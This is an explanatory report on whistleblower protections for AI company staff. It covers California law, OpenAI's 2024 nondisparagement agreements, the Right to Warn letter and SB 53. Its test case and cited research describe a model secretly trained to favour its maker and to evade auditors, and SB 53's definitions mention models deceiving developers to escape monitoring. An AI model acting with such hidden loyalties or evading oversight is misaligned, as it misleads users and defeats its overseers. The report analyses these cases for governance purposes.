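# Whistleblower protections and reporting channels for AI lab employees

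## What a whistleblower does, and what a secret change to a model would look like

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. Employees of banks, energy companies and intelligence agencies have done it, and in 2024 several current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology they were building. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, points out that most of what the public learns about how these companies build their models comes from the companies themselves. An employee is one of the few people who can check whether what the company says is true.

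Whether that employee can safely speak depends on employment law, contracts and the available reporting channels. All three would face a demanding test if a company's leaders secretly changed their model's values, meaning the priorities and dispositions it gets from training and standing instructions. The test would be whether an employee's report revealed the change, to whom, and how fast.

### How whistleblowing law works

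Whistleblower laws forbid employers from dismissing, demoting, suing or otherwise retaliating against workers for making certain kinds of report, which lawyers call protected disclosures. The central example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the legal research group LawAI, is an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. Firing that employee would discourage others from coming forward, so legislators accept a little interference with freedom of contract in return for better enforcement. Many real cases differ from this example in some way, and then the wording of the particular statute matters a great deal.

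These statutes cover employees most reliably. Protection for contractors, volunteers and former employees is less settled. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower legislation Standards*, a reference for the US House of Representatives, recommend protecting all of these groups, as well as job applicants. This is relevant to AI, where outside testers may learn of a model's risks before the public does. However, wider coverage might require developers to build extra reporting channels for people who are not on the payroll.

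Statutes also limit which reports they protect, usually to those about violations of law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law, even if the release endangers people. Some statutes go further. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which applies to federal employees, also covers a report that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

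Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. A worker can report through an internal channel (a manager, a hotline, the board), through an external channel (a regulator, a legislature), or to the press, and a statute may cover only some of these. The most important statute for AI is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most companies that develop the leading models are headquartered in California. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, but it does not list journalists among the recipients.

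Under Section 1102.5, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, not proof. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, a California appeals court has held that an employee who is wrong about the law is still protected if the belief was reasonable and in good faith. The section also covers some people who have reported nothing. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), a worker can base a claim on the employer's belief that they had made a disclosure or might make one.

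If the employer retaliates anyway, the worker can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and may get money or the old job back if they win. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes statutes that offer only these remedies from those that also pay a reward for the tip itself. The law gives a dismissed worker a claim that they must pursue, quite possibly while out of work, but it doesn't physically prevent the dismissal.

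American workers in the private sector need such statutes because most of them work "at will". Their employer can dismiss them at any time, without giving a cause, as long as the law does not forbid the reason. The First Amendment is little help because it ordinarily restrains the government, not private employers, as Melzer and Barth (2020) explain in *The Many Ways Private Employee Speech Is Protected*. There is also no general federal whistleblower statute for private employees. Congress has legislated by industry and by subject, so different laws cover railway workers, employees of food companies, and people who file workplace safety complaints.

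State law fills part of the gap. In a suit against Nevada officials, a federal appeals court held that the state's protection for safety whistleblowers gives even at-will employees a legitimate claim not to lose their jobs for a prohibited reason, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, adds specific protection for some AI staff. Judges have also developed a rule against firing people for reasons that violate clear public policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether that rule will apply, so it is risky for employees to rely on it.

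### What contracts and trade secret law forbid

A worker who feels safe from dismissal may still fear being sued over a contract. Two kinds of contract term matter here, and people often confuse them. A nondisclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. A former employee who gives a newspaper a page of training logs breaches a nondisclosure agreement. If the same person writes an article arguing from public documents that the company's promises are worthless, the article would breach a nondisparagement clause even though it reveals no confidential information.

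Nondisclosure agreements have a proper use, since without some duty of secrecy a rival could acquire a company's methods by hiring one engineer. But they are too broad. Although courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, employees can't be sure of that beforehand, and the doubt is enough to keep them quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises the problem that this doubt may silence employees even in front of reviewers the company has invited in.

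Trade secret law applies regardless of the employee's contract. An employee who wrongfully discloses valuable secret information can be sued or prosecuted. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses such information in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity therefore covers an engineer who gives training records to a lawyer only if the engineer suspects a legal violation, and it does not cover giving them to a reporter.

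### How a model gets its values, and who would see them change

Several AI companies now publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write practice conversations, example answers and rankings of possible answers, on which Anthropic can train later versions. OpenAI says its document is mainly for human readers and describes the intended behaviour without explaining how the model is trained.

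Companies also steer a model through a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies each conversation and that they can rewrite without retraining the model. It tends to be much shorter than a document like Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) observed in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution is more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

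Different people would notice a change in each of these places. Many people would see an edit to the public document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, that dozens have contributed text, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. The product staff who maintain the system prompt would see a change to it. A change made through training is harder to see. The likely witnesses are the people who prepare the data, run the training and test the result, along with anyone else who can open the records. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that such a change leaves traces in logs, data, the code's edit history and the model's numerical weights.

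Outsiders can sometimes discover what a model was trained on. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, who had no inside access, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that Anthropic had used in training but had not yet published. This worked because the model had learned a text, but a model that has learned a slant from thousands of examples may have no such text to recite.

A witness may also see the evidence and think nothing of it. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* allows Anthropic to use some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely, provided they never conflict with the constitution. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, because training lags behind the document, sometimes teaches the wrong lesson by accident, and cannot cover every situation. An employee who comes across unfamiliar training data or an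 oddly slanted answer can therefore find an innocent explanation, which will usually be correct.

### The test case

A hypothetical company publishes the values it trains its model to follow. Its chief executive orders a change, and six people retrain the deployed model to favour the company's interests when it advises users and officials. A shop owner who asks which AI service to buy gets a comparison biased towards the company's products. A legislator's aide who asks about two drafts of an AI bill hears more about the flaws of the draft the company dislikes. The company leaves its published values unchanged. Nobody suffers physical harm. Another 34 employees could find the change in the training records if they looked.

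The company is invented, but the promise it breaks resembles real ones. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic does not want Claude to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help people. Claude may still weigh legal or reputational harm that its own actions would cause Anthropic, so the boundary is not sharp, and someone who wanted to disguise a change might start there. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and to never using system messages in its own products to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

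*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users, and gives an executive at an AI company as one example of such an actor. Researchers can already train simple versions that escape detection by auditors who see only the model's answers. If the same is true of the test case, the people who can read the training records become more important.

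A statute about danger to health or safety is unlikely to cover this case, because nobody has been injured and no disaster is looming. An employee would probably have to argue that the company is deceiving its customers and that some consumer protection law forbids this, and the rule about reasonable mistakes would then matter a good deal. Safeguards that cover only changes to the constitution's text wouldn't help either. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Amanda Askell, the main author, and the latest Claude Opus model about any amendment, and will say publicly if it overrides either. The request is sensible, but the promise wouldn't apply if a chief executive changed only the training and left the constitution alone.

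In a variant of the case, a single engineer makes the same change without permission. Technical controls are more likely to work here. Requiring several people to approve each change could stop one engineer, whereas in the main case the approvers may be following the chief executive's order. The internal channel also looks more promising, because the company's leaders would want to know. But there are no accomplices who might have second thoughts, and the engineer has a strong reason to remove evidence from the records.

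### How a report succeeds

For a report to achieve anything, someone has to notice the change, understand it, decide to speak and find a channel. The recipient then has to believe the report and act on it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives the best quantitative picture of this process. It covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. These are famous cases in which the report got through, so we can learn little from them about people who saw something and kept quiet.

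At least 90% of the whistleblowers in the sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The 34 employees in the test case start out understanding much less. They could find the change, but they have no particular reason to look, and a file of training examples would not show them the chief executive's motive.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of the discovery. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases, and 20–30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases, and the social consequences were a deterrent in at least 47%. Beri and Baker expect those consequences to be severe in AI, a tight-knit industry in which a whistleblower may also be giving up a very lucrative career.

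Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% of the last reports went outside. People seem to try reporting internally, find that it fails, and then go outside, which takes time. In the test case, the ordinary chain of command ends at the person who gave the order, so only a channel that reaches the board directly has much chance of working. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) suggest seeing a lawyer before using any channel, even an internal one, to help ensure that the law protects the disclosure.

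Being believed may be the hardest part of whistleblowing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, runs one of the best-known whistleblower programmes and pays people whose tips succeed 10–30% of the resulting sanction. In its 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. Any one tip has better odds than that ratio implies, since an award can come years after the report and some useful tips never earn one. Still, the figures give an idea of how many other tips a complaint about slanted chatbot advice would compete with for attention.

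Having more potential witnesses makes it more likely that someone will notice the change, understand it and speak up, since only one of the 34 has to do so. It does little to ensure that a report is acted on, because all of them would probably turn to the same few recipients. If the board is loyal to the chief executive or the regulator is short of staff, a second report may fare no better than the first.

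What a report achieves also depends on who learns of the change. If the board learns of it, it can dismiss the chief executive and have the model retrained without telling anyone outside the company. If a government learns of it, investigators may be able to demand the records, though they may find no law to enforce and may keep what they learn confidential. The shop owner and the legislator's aide can discount the advice they received only if the public learns of the change. The quickest way to inform the public is through a journalist, but neither section 1102.5 nor the trade secret immunity would protect an employee who did that.

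## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 controversy

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the contract existed. Hundreds of people had probably signed it by May 2024, when a journalist published its terms. OpenAI withdrew most of those terms within a week. The case offers evidence on how a secret change to a model might become public, since that too would be something many insiders knew and the public did not.

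### What departing staff had to sign

On their first day, new OpenAI employees signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past disputes, so the line worried few people. But the release that OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a nondisparagement clause, a ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff and a duty to keep the agreement itself secret. Kelsey Piper of Vox first reported on the agreement, and Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage of that report. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even acknowledging the agreement was a breach of it.

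*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which tries to identify who signed the exit agreements, quotes their non-disparagement terms. Departing employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they did. The quoted terms set no cap on that liability, so a former employee who published a critical blog post could in principle have owed more than they owned.

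OpenAI's leverage came from its employees' equity. Because the company was private, staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional event at which OpenAI let current and former employees sell. The company could therefore threaten to cancel a person's equity or to block its sale. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI switched from the first threat to the second. Beth Barnes, a former employee now at the AI evaluator METR, recalled that OpenAI also would not let staff donate their equity or give it to a colleague.

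In two cases that Piper reviewed, departing employees had only seven days to sign the exit papers, although the original contract allowed 60. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a public statement quoted in Fortune (2024) that he had signed only to keep his vested equity.

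### How the agreement became public

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in the spring of 2024. According to the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised on joining, but he took on no new duties, so he could talk about the exit agreement. A few other former employees later reported that they were not bound by it either, because they had refused to sign or OpenAI had never offered it to them.

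Piper published her first report on Friday 17 May 2024. OpenAI's two most prominent safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and people were wondering why those who left said so little. OpenAI told Piper that evening that it would not take equity from people who declined to sign. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the provision that threatened to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes this reply alongside passages from Piper's two reports.

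Her second report, on 22 May, included the documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held staff equity. Several passages in them gave OpenAI wide power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. In a signed letter, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told a departing employee to sign the release or lose vested units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But another executive, Brad Lightcap, had signed exit papers with similar terms as late as 29 April.

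The exit terms were rare enough that somebody senior probably chose them, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Piper asked how they had got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). In a court declaration that year, Todor Markov, another former researcher, said Altman had "directly lied to employees". According to Futurism, Markov learned of the clause only in 2024, heard Altman deny knowledge of it at a staff meeting, and reached his conclusion after seeing the documents. The documents fit that conclusion, but Altman may also have signed them without reading every clause.

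### Who was released, and who may not have been

On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told its former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from nondisparagement "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people who negotiated their own exits are the most likely to have had mutual provisions. Some observers suspected that the founders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI had them, but nobody has confirmed it.

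It was also hard to tell who had received the message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people may have signed, but at that point only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Others may have received the email and seen no reason to announce it. The emails differed. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention it could revise. In others, it lifted the bans on criticism and recruiting but left the rest of the contract in place, including the duty of secrecy. One former employee who got the narrower version did not feel free to mention it and wrote back to ask for permission. Barnes pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

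OpenAI later described the release more broadly. In a letter to Altman, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024), both Democrats, cite a 31 July letter in which the company told a group of senators that it had voided the nondisparagement terms of all current and former employees. Read literally, that includes mutual terms. Warren and Trahan also ask for copies of the notices OpenAI sent to staff.

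OpenAI's power to block equity sales was a separate concern. The company told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This assurance is more useful to former employees who join a competitor than to those who criticise the company.

### Why the agreement kept people quiet

Someone under an ordinary confidentiality clause can still say, "I no longer trust the people running this company, and I can't tell you why," which alerts journalists and legislators that there is something to look into. OpenAI's agreement prohibited both that statement and any explanation of the silence that followed, so outsiders could easily conclude that former staff had no serious complaints. Some of the people who may have signed had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments, where their opinion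 of OpenAI carried weight. One reply to the list objected that people in such posts avoid attacking companies anyway, to seem impartial. That may be so, but their audience would still want to know about a contract that forbade them from criticizing OpenAI.

The secrecy also hid the agreement from people who had not yet left, such as Markov. Had employees known about it, they might have bargained over it or organised against it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposes a partial remedy, modelled on the notices that some internet companies post to say they have received no secret government order for data. Former employees who are free to speak would say so publicly, so the silence of others would suggest that they are not.

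Barnes thought other pressures mattered more, namely the confidentiality agreements that staff had already signed and the informal power of companies. A company can lose interest in joint research with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. Barnes is probably right about detailed allegations, which confidentiality would have blocked anyway. But the nondisparagement clause was the main contractual obstacle to warning, without giving details, that something was wrong.

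A court probably would not have enforced the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people equity that they had already earned. Employees had also agreed at the outset only to a "general release", which is hard to interpret as accepting a lifelong ban on criticism. Barnes later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

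Two other rules might have helped. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on workers' right to organise, had ruled against severance agreements with broad nondisparagement and confidentiality terms. But the ruling is based on workers' right to act together over working conditions, which may not extend to criticism of an AI model. A section of California's Government Code protects statements about conduct that the speaker has reason to believe is unlawful, so it would not cover a complaint that OpenAI was reckless but not acting unlawfully.

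These arguments were of limited use to someone with a week to decide. OpenAI would have had to sue to enforce the ban on criticism, but it could keep a former employee out of a tender offer just by leaving them off the list, and the former employee would then have had to sue.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the release, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, but all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

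The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop using vested equity to punish such criticism. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be free to discuss risks in public if trade secrets were protected. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

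The signatories argued that the law left a gap. AI companies had only weak duties to tell governments what they knew about their models' dangers. Ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", they wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The test case may fall into that gap. The letter would arguably cover slanted advice, since the signatories count manipulation among the risks of AI. But an employee could not rely on the letter in court, because it is only a request.

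The letter contained few specifics. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo made only one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. One possible explanation for the lack of detail is the agreements that people must sign to work at OpenAI.

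Microsoft then reversed its denial. After a former OpenAI employee's report and questions from the press, the company admitted that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, according to Warren and Trahan. This is a closer parallel to a hidden change in a model than the exit agreements are, because insiders knew that a deployment had bypassed a safety check and the public found out at least 17 months later.

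### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements, and their lawyer followed up with a letter to the agency's chair dated 1 July 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains the legal basis, an SEC rule that prohibits companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

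Warren and Trahan quote the main allegations, which are that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that its agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up the rewards Congress created for successful tips. The agreements were allegedly confidential too. If these allegations are right, OpenAI's contracts obstructed the reporting channel that whistleblower law protects most firmly. Employees who knew the law might have ignored such terms, but anyone relying on the contract alone would have thought they needed the company's permission to report it.

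ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the whistleblowers' letter urged the SEC to act swiftly and aggressively. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblowing, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms. He also asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would void such terms.

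More than two years later, no outcome of the complaint appears to be public. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have acted on the complaint. But for the whistleblowers' former colleagues, and for anyone deciding whether to report something similar, the practical effect is much the same as if it had not.

### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, had also used nondisparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in mid-2024 that it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

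McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that their agreement had explicitly barred them from discussing its existence. McCandlish then clarified that he did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential nondisparagement agreements. He said that everyone was now free to disclose theirs, and that the company would still honour mutual agreements.

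A startup founder in the discussion defended Anthropic by pointing out that both clauses are common in severance templates. Someone who turns down ordinary severance loses a few weeks' or months' extra pay but keeps their equity. This differs from OpenAI's terms, and Anthropic's probably did less to keep people quiet. However, Anthropic was slow to disclose its old terms. It started changing its contracts about two weeks after Piper's first report, but described the old ones publicly only after an outsider drew attention to them.

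Little comparable information is public about the other large developers. One former OpenAI employee mentioned a nonsolicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and called it far more normal, in part because it expired.

### How fast the secret came out

According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had used lifelong nondisparagement terms since at least 2017 and had tied them to equity since 2019. The terms stayed out of public view for about seven years, and their link to equity for about five. OpenAI apologised one day after the first public report, announced new terms after five days and wrote to former staff after six.

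If 500 people left OpenAI at an even pace between 2017 and 2024, they kept the agreement out of the press for roughly 1,750 person-years. Departures probably increased as the company grew, so the true figure may be closer to half that. At that rate, the six people in the test case would keep their secret for more than a century. This estimate shouldn't be used as a forecast, because OpenAI's former staff faced a penalty for exactly this disclosure and some may have thought the terms were normal. But it does suggest that having many witnesses helps little when they all face the same threat.

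OpenAI's quick retreat is also a poor guide to the test case, in which a chief executive is accused of slanting a model's advice. OpenAI's documents were unambiguous, current employees were angry because their own money was at stake, and the company could easily replace the paperwork. That executive could deny the accusation, blame imperfect training or promise a review, and the employees' equity would not depend on the answer. The route also matters, since a journalist's report got results within days, while the complaint to the SEC has produced no visible result in more than two years.

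### What one of the six could say

Suppose that one of the six people who retrained the model left the invented company in 2023, on the terms OpenAI then used. After signing, they could not reveal the retraining, or even publish an article arguing from the model's public answers that it favoured the company. They also could not explain their silence. The law would still have protected some reports to government, but the contract implied otherwise. If they had refused to sign, they could have criticised the company in general terms, but they would have risked losing most of what they owned.

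If the company now follows the policy OpenAI announced in 2024, the same person can say publicly that they don't trust its promises about its model. Jacob Coxon made a comparable exit in September 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, and that his resignation post drew more than 115 million views. He warned about where the race between AI companies was leading, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. A former member of the six who spoke that generally would attract attention without telling anyone what to look for.

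The former employee could be more specific by asking the public model and its rivals the shop owner's question a few hundred times each and publishing the comparison. Every answer in it would be public. The company might still claim that the idea for the test came from confidential knowledge, and the results would show a slant but not that anyone had ordered it. The order and the training records would remain confidential, as they were in 2023.

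Money also remains a reason for caution. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and people who leave may wait a long time to sell their stock. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his vested equity, a huge part of his net worth. Ho was not accusing the company of anything, but someone in his position who knew about a secret change would have to trust OpenAI's promise before speaking.

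## California's 2025 frontier AI law

A former OpenAI employee bound by the old exit agreement had some legal right to speak to the government but could not be sure of it. California removed part of that doubt with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting certain dangers. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

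The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out its whistleblower rules in three new sections of the Labor Code, 1107 to 1107.2. They apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since, because companies keep training larger models.

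### Two tiers of protection

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law, still applies to AI companies, and SB 53 adds to the violations that an employee can report. A developer now breaks state law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. A large developer also breaks the law if it departs from its own framework. Before 2026, an engineer who saw the company ignore a published safety promise might have had no illegal act to report. Kodama and Chen point out that all employees based in California can now report such a breach, whatever their role.

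SB 53's second, narrower tier of protection covers dangerous activities that break no law. It protects only covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger".

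The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a foreseeable risk that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

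Which employees are covered is less clear and depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 defines the term twice. The Labor Code definition includes tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) if this causes death, injury or loss of property. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The definition in the Business and Professions Code, which governs what companies must report, is nearly the same but leaves out loss of property.

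This small difference could extend protection to many more people. LawAI argues that anyone who works on information security might be covered, because they are in some sense responsible for preventing theft or tampering that causes someone to lose property. On a narrow reading, only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk would be covered. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to settle the question.

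A company's notice of these rights may help employees tell whether they are covered. A frontier developer must either display the notice in the workplace or send it to each covered employee every year and have them acknowledge it. An employee who has acknowledged a notice sent to them has good evidence that the company considers them covered, but a notice posted in the workplace is little evidence of this.

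### Who may receive a report

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means the state or federal one. The second doubt seems minor, because the law also requires the Attorney General to send the state Legislature a summary of employees' reports, which only makes sense for California's.

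Section 1102.5 gives employees a wider choice of where to report illegal acts. It protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, and testimony before a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. Legislative hearings are often open, so testimony is the closest thing in either statute to a protected way of telling the public. But a legislator would first need a reason to call a hearing.

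Neither statute lists journalists or outside evaluators among the recipients. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. An employee who tells a visiting safety tester about a problem therefore takes a risk, as does a tester who repeats it. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a nondisclosure agreement can stop evaluators from going to a regulator or even to the company's board.

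LawAI also criticises the external channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 opens to covered employees, partly addresses this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, officials must keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security.

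### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can anonymously report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. The employee need only believe in good faith that the information indicates one of these. This is a lower standard than "reasonable cause to believe", because an honest suspicion is enough even if the evidence is thin.

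SB 53 sets a higher standard for protection against retaliation than for using the channel. As LawAI points out, a covered employee whose suspicion is sincere but not reasonable could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under SB 53. Employees could realistically lose their anonymity because SB 53 does not forbid a company to try to identify the reporter, and the pool of suspects is small if only covered employees can use the channel. LawAI thinks that section 1102.5 probably protects other employees who use the channel to report a violation of law, but it is uncertain whether companies will let them use it.

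The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This duty does not cover an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but SB 53 does not expressly forbid showing them the report. The law also does not specify who runs the channel. LawAI gives the example of an in-house legal team, whose duty is to the company and not to the reporter.

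### Proof, remedies and penalties

A company that fires a whistleblower can usually cite another reason, such as poor performance or a reorganisation, but SB 53 makes that defence harder to establish. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. According to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California employment law, the California Supreme Court confirmed in January 2022 that a similar rule applies to Section 1102.5 claims.

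A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case is pending. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rules, and must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force while the company appeals. This could help someone who can't afford to spend two years out of work waiting for a verdict.

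SB 53 lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but Luskin notes that it does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages. The omission should make little difference to someone who reported a violation of law, because SB 53 preserves other remedies and, as Seyfarth explains, section 1102.5 makes the employer liable for damages. It might matter more to someone who reported a catastrophic risk but no legal violation, though LawAI reads the Labor Code's general remedies as available in that case too.

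LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. The fine is unlikely to deter such a company from retaliating, though the prospect of a lawsuit under the law might.

### How contractors lost their protection

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and early drafts of SB 53 were similarly broad. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, restricted the new protections to employees in certain safety roles.

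The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Nobody has publicly explained who asked for the contractor change. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson said the office could not name those involved.

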